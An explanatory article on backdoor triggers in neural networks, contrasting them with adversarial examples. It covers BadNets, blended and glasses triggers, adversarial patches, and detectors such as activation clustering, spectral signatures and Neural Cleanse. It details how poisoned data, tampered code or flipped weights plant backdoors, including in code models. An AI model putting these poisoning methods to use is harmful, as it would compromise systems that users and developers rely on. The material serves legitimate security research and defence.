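# Backdoor triggers in neural networks, and how a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

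## What a backdoor trigger and an adversarial example are

A backdoor (or trojan) in a neural network is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model err, although nobody has tampered with the model itself. Both attacks often cause the same mistake, such as a car's vision system taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. This overlap makes a backdoor hard to define.

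### Classifiers, labels and loss

Most of the early work on both attacks concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the function depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the standard procedure, in which a training algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimise a loss function. For a classifier, the loss is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise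 the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way.

An attacker can use the same calculation with the weights held fixed. The gradient with respect to the input then shows which pixels to change, and in which direction, to make the model's answer worse. Many adversarial examples are made this way. A backdoor attacker more often lets training run as designed but corrupts the training data.

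### The backdoor attack

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, write a triggered input as x + Δ, where Δ is the attacker's pattern. Not every trigger can be added to an image, so a more general notation uses a trigger function T, which takes a clean input x and returns the triggered version T(x). T might paste a small square into a corner of a picture or insert a phrase into a sentence. The attacker also picks a target label. The attack succeeds if the model's output f(x) is still the correct label for nearly all clean inputs and f(T(x)) is the target label for nearly all inputs, whatever their correct label. Some backdoors are narrower and respond to the trigger only on inputs from certain classes.

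Two metrics measure how well a backdoor works. Clean data accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly. It should match the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, which makes the attack hard to notice because a developer who tests the model on ordinary held-out data sees nothing wrong. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. According to Gao and colleagues, this rate is usually close to 100% when the attacker controls the whole training process.

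The attacker can plant the backdoor in several places. The training data is the obvious one, because developers collect much of it from the web or from volunteers. In the simplest version, which the BadNets attack of 2017 made well known, the attacker stamps the trigger on some training images and changes their labels to the target. The attacker can also plant the backdoor in the training code, because machine learning frameworks depend on third-party packages that few users audit. Gao and colleagues judge that this route requires the least access, since the attacker doesn't need to see the data or the model, and that it could reach the most victims.

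An attacker can also change the weights of an existing model. They can download a popular pretrained model, retrain it on crafted data and republish it. If their program shares a server with the victim's, they can use a hardware fault known as rowhammer to flip bits of the weights in memory while the model is running. Inspecting the stored model file won't reveal this change. Backdoors can also enter through outsourced training, where the contractor controls the whole process, or federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model and a few of them may be hostile.

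After a backdoor is planted, someone still has to present the trigger for the attack to work. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training and test data.

### Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and patches

By 2004, researchers had found inputs that evade linear spam filters. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who showed that image-recognising networks have the same weakness. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the network f give a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it by minimising the size of r plus the loss for label l. For every network and every image they studied,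 they found a hard-to-see change that made the network err. In one set of examples, the network labelled several quite different photographs "ostrich" after such changes.

Random noise does not have this effect. A network still correctly labeled about half of the handwritten digits that noise had made almost unreadable to a person, but none of the far less distorted digits made to mislead it. A relatively large fraction of these examples also misled networks trained separately on different data, so the flaw could not be an accident of one training run.

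Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only a linear model, which classifies an input x by the value of a weighted sum w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the sum becomes w·x + w·η. If no input value may change by more than ε, the most damaging change moves each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n input values and weights of average size m, this shifts the sum by εmn. An image has many pixels, so the shift can be large even when the change to each pixel is tiny. For deep networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a single step was enough to produce adversarial examples. On a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, changes of 0.25 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised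 the error to 99%. The problem remains after a decade of defences, and a 2026 theoretical paper is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

In all of this work the attacker computes a separate change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would work on nearly all images. They wanted a vector v, below a fixed size, such that f(x + v) differs from f(x) with high probability over natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does so, then shrinks v back to the permitted size. The limit was 10 units per pixel, where an average image's largest value is about 250.

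On six standard networks that nobody had tampered with, the resulting vectors changed the label of 78% to 94% of images not used to compute them. A vector computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half the labels on each of the other five. Most images ended up with one of a few dominant labels, although nobody had specified a target. After one network was retrained on perturbed images, a newly computed vector still changed 76% of the labels, down from 94%.

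An adversarial patch resembles a trigger even more closely. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) drops the requirement that the change be invisible and optimises a conspicuous sticker to maximise the probability of one chosen label, averaged over many background images, positions, rotations and sizes. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, the same network returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, worked much less well. The patch also transferred to a network not used to design it, though it had to be larger to work reliably there. Judging only by the photographs, a reader could reasonably call the patch a backdoor trigger, because it is a small printed pattern that produces the attacker's chosen label in almost any scene, but the network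 had no backdoor.

### How surveys tell the two apart

Surveys usually distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples by which stage of the pipeline the attacker interferes with, whether the model changes, and whether one trigger works on all inputs.

Backdoors and adversarial examples are most commonly distinguished by the stage of the attack. Yin, Wang and colleagues, for example, describe backdoors as a training-time attack and adversarial attacks as a testing-time one. This is roughly right, but a backdoor attacker also has to act at test time, and attacks that flip bits in memory happen long after training has ended. Surveys disagree on how to classify these bit flips. Gao and colleagues count them among backdoor attacks, while Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, list them separately as "weight attacks".

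A cleaner test is whether the attack changes the model. Wu and colleagues write all these attacks as one optimisation problem with three parts: the alteration should be hard to notice, clean inputs should keep their correct labels, and the altered input should receive the attacker's label. The third part is a loss on the altered input, and it differs only in which model is used, an altered one for a backdoor and the benign one for an adversarial example. *CUBA* (2025), which proposes a backdoor attack without a single fixed target label, also treats the permanent change to the parameters as the fundamental distinction.

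The results above show that reach does not separate backdoors from adversarial examples. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, say the "key difference" is that one trigger can make any poisoned model err on any input, whereas the attacker perturbs a specific input to make an adversarial example. They acknowledge that perturbations can also apply to many inputs and transfer across models, but say such attacks are less effective. That may well be true, but it is a difference of degree, and it can only be small when a universal perturbation works on nine images in ten.

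Gao and colleagues describe the universal patch as a kind of "ghost" backdoor that exists even in a clean model. They say backdoors still differ in two ways. Their triggers have a higher success rate, and the attacker can choose any pattern, while a universal patch depends on the model. The second difference is more substantial, because a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first and alters the model to respond to it, whereas a patch attacker has to find a pattern that works on an existing model. This difference is weaker than it was in 2020, however, because many attackers have since used universal perturbations as their triggers. *BackWeak* (2025) asks whether an attacker who does this has implanted a genuine backdoor or merely found an adversarial perturbation.

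### One input, two routes to the same error

A backdoor can be hard to detect even in a model with only three inputs, x1, x2 and t, where t is 0 in all clean data. A clean classifier outputs "go" if x1 + x2 is above 0 and "stop" otherwise. A poisoned classifier outputs "go" if x1 + x2 + 10t is above 0 and "stop" otherwise. The two classifiers always agree on clean data, so no accuracy test on that data can distinguish them.

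For the input (-2, -1, 0), the sum is -3, and both models correctly output "stop". An attacker who raises x1 and x2 equally must raise each by more than 1.5 to get "go", and this works on both models. An attacker who knows about the backdoor can instead leave x1 and x2 unchanged and set t to 0.4, which adds 4 to the poisoned model's sum and nothing to the clean model's.

| Input (x1, x2, t) | Clean model | Poisoned model |
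|---|---|---|
| Original (-2, -1, 0) | sum -3, "stop" | sum -3, "stop" |
| x1 and x2 raised by 1.6 (-0.4, 0.6, 0) | sum 0.2, "go" | sum 0.2, "go" |
| Trigger set (-2, -1, 0.4) | sum -3, "stop" | sum 1, "go" |

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial example can both make a poisoned model return "go" when it should return "stop", so the output alone doesn't show which one caused the error. A defender who has the input and a clean copy of the model can easily tell by comparing how the two models respond, but defenders seldom have a clean copy.

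A search for an adversarial example can also find the backdoor trigger. Suppose an attacker knows nothing of the backdoor and runs Goodfellow and colleagues' method on the poisoned model, changing all three inputs by the same amount. The attack succeeds if each input changes by more than 0.25, and most of the effect comes through t. In real networks, the search need not find the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that an attack aimed at the target label may pass through the backdoor or may find an unrelated shortcut. A picture of a cat can be classified as "dog" because the backdoor fired or because the change made it resemble what the network recognizes as a dog, and the attack's success does not show which.

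Honest training could also produce the poisoned model, without any attacker. Because t is 0 in every clean example, clean data give no information about how much weight t should have. If training starts from random weights and nothing penalises large ones, the weight on t stays at its initial value. It is unlikely but possible for that value to be 10, in which case the trained model would be numerically identical to the poisoned one.

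### Four candidate criteria

A model that nobody has tampered with can produce the same wrong label as a backdoored one, so the wrong label alone doesn't establish that there is a backdoor. The literature contains at least four criteria for what makes something a backdoor, and a single definition often mixes several of them.

If a backdoor is defined by its effect, a model has one whenever some change to its inputs reliably produces a wrong label. That definition would include every ordinary network that the toaster sticker misleads.

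If a backdoor is defined by its origin, a neural network has one when someone has altered it to make it respond to a trigger. *BackWeak* takes this view and reserves the word "trigger" for patterns that work only because of malicious manipulation.

A backdoor can be defined by its secret, meaning that only the attacker can activate it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how cryptographers made this idea precise with a backdoor key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) expresses it as significant extra power for whoever holds the backdoor.

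Under a functional definition, a network has a backdoor if the trigger makes it do something distinct from its main task, rather than just do that task badly. This reading fits Gao and colleagues' description of an attacker-chosen "sub-task", although in most of the attacks they review, the sub-task is only to return the wrong label.

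## 2017 and 2018: patches, blended patterns and changed labels

Many later backdoor attacks followed the pattern of two papers from 2017. The attacks in both papers rely on relabelled training images and differ mainly in how much of the training process the attacker controls.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on validation images that the company has never seen. A dishonest company has to create the backdoor through the choice of weights alone, because the user would notice if it attached a second network to detect the trigger and override the first network's answer.

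Gu and colleagues inserted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They copied a randomly chosen fraction of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies and gave them the labels they wanted the network to output. They then trained the network on the enlarged dataset, sometimes adjusting settings such as the step size so that training would converge.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, or a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no clean image could set off the backdoor. With the single pixel, they tried to make the network misread each digit as each of the other nine, which gave 90 attacks. In every attack, at least 99.91% of triggered images received the attacker's label, while the error on clean images rose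 by at most 0.17 percentage points from a baseline of 0.5%.

In another version, the network had to label each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images was marginally lower than that of the network trained without the backdoor. The network still has to recognise the digit to give the attacker's label, so it has learned a second, trivial rule. An input change that merely confused the network would not produce these labels.

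The digit attack poisoned a large share of the training images. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues plot results for training sets in which 10%, 33% or 50% of the images carried the trigger. Increasing the share made the backdoor more reliable and slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, but 10% was enough for the attack to work.

In the second test, the network had to locate US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with a trigger on them as speed limit signs.

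| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | not tested | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The averages would pass most validation tests, but the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed limit signs by 12 points. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

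A variant of this experiment gives the best evidence that the tampering, not the sticker, caused the errors. The attacker trained the network to give any sign with a yellow square a random wrong label. The square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign, and the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. Guessing among three classes would give about 33%, so the backdoored network must have been recognising the signs to score so far below that.

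### What survived retraining

Many developers download a trained network and adapt it to a new task, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network, kept its convolutional layers (the early layers, which extract visual features) and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one derived from a US network without a backdoor. When the signs carried the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell only to 70.2%.

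The part of the network that detects the trigger survived retraining. In the US network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present, and the same neurons responded to the sticker on Swedish signs. Retraining had replaced the layers that turned this signal into a label, so the attacker could still cause more errors but could no longer rely on getting a particular wrong label.

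The attacker can strengthen the effect by multiplying the input weights of those neurons before publishing the model. With a factor of 20, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and to 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract matches this strengthened attack, and accuracy fell much less without the multiplication.

### Blended patterns and glasses

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker with far less control, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few training examples, as a dishonest member of a data collection team might. The target is a face recognition system that controls access to a building, and the attacker wants it to identify anyone who shows the trigger as someone with access. Chen and colleagues call the trigger a "key",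 after the secret password that opens a backdoor in ordinary software.

The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people and a network that was 97.83% accurate on clean faces. In the simplest attack, the key was a single photograph. The researchers added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data under another person's name. In all ten runs, the trained network gave that name to the photograph and to every new noisy copy. This is closer to memorising one input than to learning a trigger that works on any face.

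For a general trigger, they blended a pattern into the whole image:

x' = (1 - α)x + ατ

Here x is a face, τ is a pattern of the same size and α sets how strongly the pattern shows. At α = 0.2, each pixel is 80% face and 20% pattern. One pattern was a Hello Kitty cartoon and the other was random noise, which people find harder to notice at the same strength. The attacker can use one value of α for the poisoned training images and another at test time. With 115 poisoned images, the attack success rates were:

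| Pattern | α in training | Test α = 0.1 | Test α = 0.2 | Test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 37% | 83% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 24% | 75% | not reported |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 3% | 38% | 69% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 2% | 54% | 97% |

Chen and colleagues kept the pattern faint in training to hide it from anyone who might inspect the data. They made it stronger at test time because success always rose with the strength of the test trigger.

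A faint training trigger can also make the backdoor more sensitive. Suppose the network gives a poisoned example the target label only if the trigger adds 1 to that label's score. If the training trigger has strength 0.2, it needs a weight of 5, and the same trigger at full strength then adds 5. If the training trigger has strength 1, a weight of 1 is enough, and a test trigger of strength 0.2 adds only 0.2.

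*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for linear models. If the test trigger is held fixed, the model's learned response to the trigger direction first grows as the training trigger gets stronger, because the model learns little from a very faint trigger, and then shrinks. The paper found the same peak in attack success in ResNet-18, a standard deep network, with 5% of the data poisoned. Chen and colleagues' results fit this only loosely. The fainter Hello Kitty pattern did better with 115 poisoned images, but the stronger one did better with 230.

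Blending a pattern over a whole image is hard to do in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried accessories as triggers. They pasted a picture of glasses onto faces, replacing the pixels underneath. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%. The rate was similar when they made the sunglasses faint in training (α = 0.2) and fully visible at test time. But large black-framed glasses treated the same way succeeded only 7% of the time with 57 images, perhaps because they cover less of the face. With 577 images, every pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time.

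The attack needs few examples partly because each class is small. Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but an average person in it has fewer than 500 images, so the poisoned images would make up about a tenth of the examples for the target person.

The results with real glasses were more mixed. Five people were photographed from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses. For each person, the poison consisted of 20 photographs of the other four plus digitally edited images. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two people using 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well.

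Glasses can reasonably be classed as either a semantic trigger or a patch, because the attacker pastes on a fixed pattern that is also an ordinary object. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give glasses as an example of a semantic trigger but discuss Chen and colleagues' attack under patches.

### Why training learns the trigger

In these attacks, the network learns to detect the trigger from the training data alone, because every example with the trigger has the target label and the trigger looks much the same each time, while faces, digits and signs vary.

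The small classifier from the previous section, with inputs x1, x2 and t, shows how this happens. Suppose it outputs a probability p of "go", and training uses the standard loss for such a model. Each example then changes the weight on t in proportion to (y - p)t, where y is 1 if the example's label is "go" and 0 if it is "stop". In clean data t is 0, so clean examples never change this weight. A poisoned example has t = 1 and y = 1, so it always increases the weight.

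Poisoned examples also disturb the weights on x1 and x2, because some of them pair an input that should give "stop" with the label "go". But the clean examples outnumber them and pull those weights back. Once the weight on t is large, p is close to 1 on the poisoned examples, so they hardly affect training any more. The model therefore learns the backdoor and stays accurate on clean inputs. The dark corner of the MNIST images is an input like t.

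In deep networks, researchers have looked for the shortcut by measuring how quickly the network learns. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the training loss separately for clean and poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with nine different attacks, including those of Gu and Chen. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and in six the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. They concluded that the backdoor task is much easier to learn than the clean task.

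This tendency is strong but has exceptions. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of many attacks and defences, also found that networks learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones in most cases. With BadNets, however, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned examples, though the network still learned the backdoor well in the end. Networks learned the backdoor faster when there was more poisoned data or the trigger was stronger, which may explain why the two studies disagree about BadNets. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attributes the fast learning to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to pick up the simplest features that predict the label.

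A network also needs spare capacity to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorisation capacity roughly as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorise while still classifying correctly. Large networks have plenty of this capacity. Poisoning can plant a backdoor only if the capacity is above zero for the inputs a trigger can produce, and whenever it is, some attack exists.

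Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, go further and treat the trigger as another feature of the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. They assume that a successful trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. On this view, an attacker exploits the same process by which a network learns to recognise a rare dog breed from a few pictures.

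### How much poison, and how strong a trigger

The fewer examples an attacker poisons, the stronger the trigger must be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived this tradeoff exactly for a model with a single adjustable nonlinear feature. If the feature stays fixed during training, poisoning 100 times fewer examples requires a trigger 10 times stronger. If the model adapts the feature to the data, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger, because training on the poisoned examples turns the feature into a trigger detector. In both cases, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned fraction, so it is tiny when that fraction is small.

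Chen and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check of whether fixed features make poisoning harder. They repeated their attacks on a network pretrained on clean faces, retraining only the last layer on poisoned data. With the faint purple sunglasses as the trigger, the attack needed 1,154 poisoned images to pass 90% success, where 57 had been enough before. This is consistent with fixed features making poisoning harder. But the attack became easier with the random noise pattern, reaching 99.86% success with 11 images, so it also matters whether the fixed features already pick up the pattern.

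*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. For linear regression, the proof assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and a larger training set requires a stronger poisoned example.

A backdoor's success also depends on the trigger pattern. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that the best trigger of a given size moves inputs in the direction in which clean data become rare fastest. Flynn and colleagues similarly find that triggers work best along directions in which clean data vary least. In both cases, few clean examples resemble the triggered inputs, so little in the training data counteracts what the model learns from the poisoned examples.

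### The adversarial patch as a comparison

The toaster sticker that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017 has much the same effect as a backdoor trigger but needs no poisoned training data. Their explanation is that a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to pick out the most salient object, and the optimised patch is more salient than any real object.

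They tested patches of various sizes, placing each at random positions on 400 images. They optimised one version against a single network and another against five networks at once. They optimised a third against four networks and tested it on a fifth, to imitate an attacker without access to the target. The patch kept much of its effect even when they disguised it as a tie-dyed peace sign.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker needs | Result |
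|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | one pixel of 784 | control of training | at least 99.91% success |
| Gu and colleagues, signs | sticker the size of a Post-it note | control of training | 90% to 94% success |
| Chen and colleagues | pasted-on sunglasses | 57 poisoned images, no knowledge of the model | about 90% success |
| Brown and colleagues | optimised patch | the weights of the target or of similar networks | success depends on patch size |

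The difference in size is large, although these figures come from different tasks and a handwritten digit is much easier to attack than a photograph of a kitchen table. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) tested other classifiers with toaster patches that covered 5% of the image. A single pixel can also fool an unaltered network. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that did this on most images of 32 by 32 pixels, but its attacker had to search for a new pixel for each image and could not choose which wrong label the network gave, whereas the BadNets attacker chose the label and used the same pixel every time.

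Altering the model also let the attacker choose any pattern as the trigger, such as a flower or a blank yellow square. Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier adversarial glasses, which an attacker had to design separately for each wearer. Their own glasses could come from a shop, and anyone who knew the key could wear them. When they tried other glasses as a wrong key, the success rate was 0%, so the choice of glasses worked somewhat like a secret key.

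The backdoor attacker, however, needs access to the training process or the training data. This does not always make the attack harder to carry out. Someone who has never seen the model can carry out Chen and colleagues' attack by adding a few dozen images to the training data, while a patch attacker needs the target network or good substitutes for it.

The early papers distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples by comparing the backdoored network with an honestly trained one. Gu and colleagues require the two networks to classify triggered inputs differently, which rules out the toaster patch because an honestly trained network makes the same mistake. Seddik and Seddik likewise write that a trigger that already works on the clean classifier, without any poisoning, "is not a backdoor".

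Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, and they expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed. A network that resists small perturbations can still learn a rule about yellow stickers, because networks are trained to recognise features and respond to them.

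## 2018 to 2020: the first detectors and the triggers they assumed

Accuracy tests on clean data can't reveal a backdoor like those of 2017, so a defender has to look for other traces, and the options depend on what the defender has access to. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) sorts defences by stage into those that need the training data, those that need only the finished model, and those that could run while the model is in use. Researchers designed the first detectors for the triggers of 2017, and each detector depends on some property that those triggers happened to have.

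### Traces in the training data

A company that trains its own network on data from strangers has both the poisoned and the clean images but doesn't know which are which. Two papers from late 2018 proposed ways to separate them by examining the trained network's activations. The network labels both a real speed limit sign and a poisoned stop sign with a sticker "speed limit", but it detects the features of a speed limit sign in the first image and a stop sign plus the sticker in the second. The activations should therefore differ even though the labels agree.

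In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues train the network on the untrusted data, then run every training example through it and record the last hidden layer's activations. For each class, they reduce each example's activations to ten numbers and split the examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around centres. K-means returns two clusters even if no examples are poisoned, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

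The most reliable way to decide whether a cluster was poisoned was to train a new network without it, then use that network to classify the cluster's examples. The new network mostly gives clean examples the label they came with, but it mostly assigns poisoned ones to the class they had before they were relabeled, because it has never learned the trigger. The cluster's score is the number of examples that get their given label divided by the number in the most common other class, and a score below 1 counts as poisoned. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54.

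Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes less computation because it needs no retraining. Poisoned examples should form a small cluster, while a clean class should split roughly in half. But two of the clean classes split 70 to 30, and a traffic sign class in which 30% of the examples were poisoned split 71 to 29, so size alone would not have distinguished them. A third test, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was higher for most poisoned classes than for clean ones, but the same traffic sign class scored 0.09 with and without poison.

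With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6%, so the separation comes mostly from what the network has learned. The method was also 100% accurate on traffic signs and on film reviews where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. To repair the digit network, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues restored the poisoned images' original labels and continued training the network on them. This took 14 passes through those images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch.

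They also tested whether a very varied class would confuse the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and accuracy was still 99.9%. Their explanation is that training did little to separate 7s from 8s, because the network didn't have to tell them apart, but it still had to distinguish all three digits from a 4.

### Scoring outliers

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use the activations but give each example an outlier score. For each class they compute the mean activation vector R̂ and the direction v along which the activations vary most, which they find by singular value decomposition. An example x with activations R(x) gets the score

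τ = ((R(x) - R̂) · v)²

The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains from scratch.

The method depends on v pointing towards the poison. Suppose 5% of the class is poisoned, the mean activations of the clean and poisoned groups are 12 units apart, and each group has variance 1 in every direction. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 6.84 to the variance along the line between the means. The total variance along that line is about 7.8, compared with 1 in any perpendicular direction, so v lies along the line. A typical poisoned example is 11.4 units from the overall mean along v and scores about 130, while clean examples score 1.4 on average.

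Tran and colleagues prove more generally that the scores separate the groups whenever the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group in every direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. This means a distance of about 11σ for 5% poison and about 77σ for 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so scarcer poison may still be detectable at smaller distances.

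They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers as small as one pixel, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. With 500, the removal step left at most 7 poisoned images in the main experiments. With 250, it left between 0 and 57. The retrained networks gave triggered images the target label at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The 57 leftover images came from the weakest backdoor, which had succeeded only 74% of the time. This makes sense, since a trigger that the network has only partly learned should change the activations less.

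The defender has to guess the bound. With a bound of 500, the defender discards 750 images from every class, nearly all of them clean. Accuracy on clean test images still stayed between 92% and 93%.

Both methods assume that the trigger makes the activations of poisoned images separable from those of clean ones. This is plausible for a sticker on a mislabelled image, because only the sticker explains the label. Tran and colleagues wrote that an undetectable attack would have to rule out these signatures or show that training never creates them. Within a year, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested their method against poisoned images that had correct labels and showed no trigger. The poisoned and clean activations overlapped too much for spectral signatures to separate them reliably. Even when the defender knew which class to inspect and flagged more images than the attacker had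 poisoned, the method found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, though it found almost half of them for one pair.

Spectral signature detection is still used against attacks that change labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

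### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a network usually has no access to its training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) assume that the defender has only the model and some correctly labelled clean images. If a small trigger sends every image to label t, the smallest change that sends every image to t can't be larger than the trigger. For a label without a backdoor, the smallest change should be much larger. The defender can therefore compute this change for every label and look for one that is unusually small. This approach became known as trigger inversion.

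A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which is a full-sized image, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

x' = (1 - m)x + mΔ

Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. This is the same blend that Chen, Liu and colleagues used for their faint patterns in 2017, except that each pixel has its own strength. For each label t, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise

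loss(t, f(x')) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is small when the network labels the altered images t. The second is a penalty on the size of the mask, where |m| is the sum of its values, so a trigger that replaces a 4 by 4 square has size 16. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with label t.

The result is a list of mask sizes, one for each label. Suppose a network has seven labels and the sizes are 14, 62, 66, 70, 73, 77 and 84. The median is 70. The distances from the median are 56, 8, 4, 0, 3, 7 and 14, and the median of these distances is 7. Multiplying this by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives about 10.4. The anomaly index of the first label is 56 divided by 10.4, or 5.4. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its mask is smaller than the median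 and its index is above 2, so they would flag the first label but not the second, which has an index of 0.8.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two came from an earlier attack that used triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The search also produced a trigger that the defender could use to repair the model. They stamped this trigger on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them for one pass.

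| Model | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Attack success before repair | After retraining on clean images only | After retraining with recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10 labels | 16 | 12 | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| German traffic signs, 43 labels | 16 | 15 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces, 1,283 labels | 25 | 23 | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces, 65 labels | 576 | 171 | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
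| Faces, 2,622 labels, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
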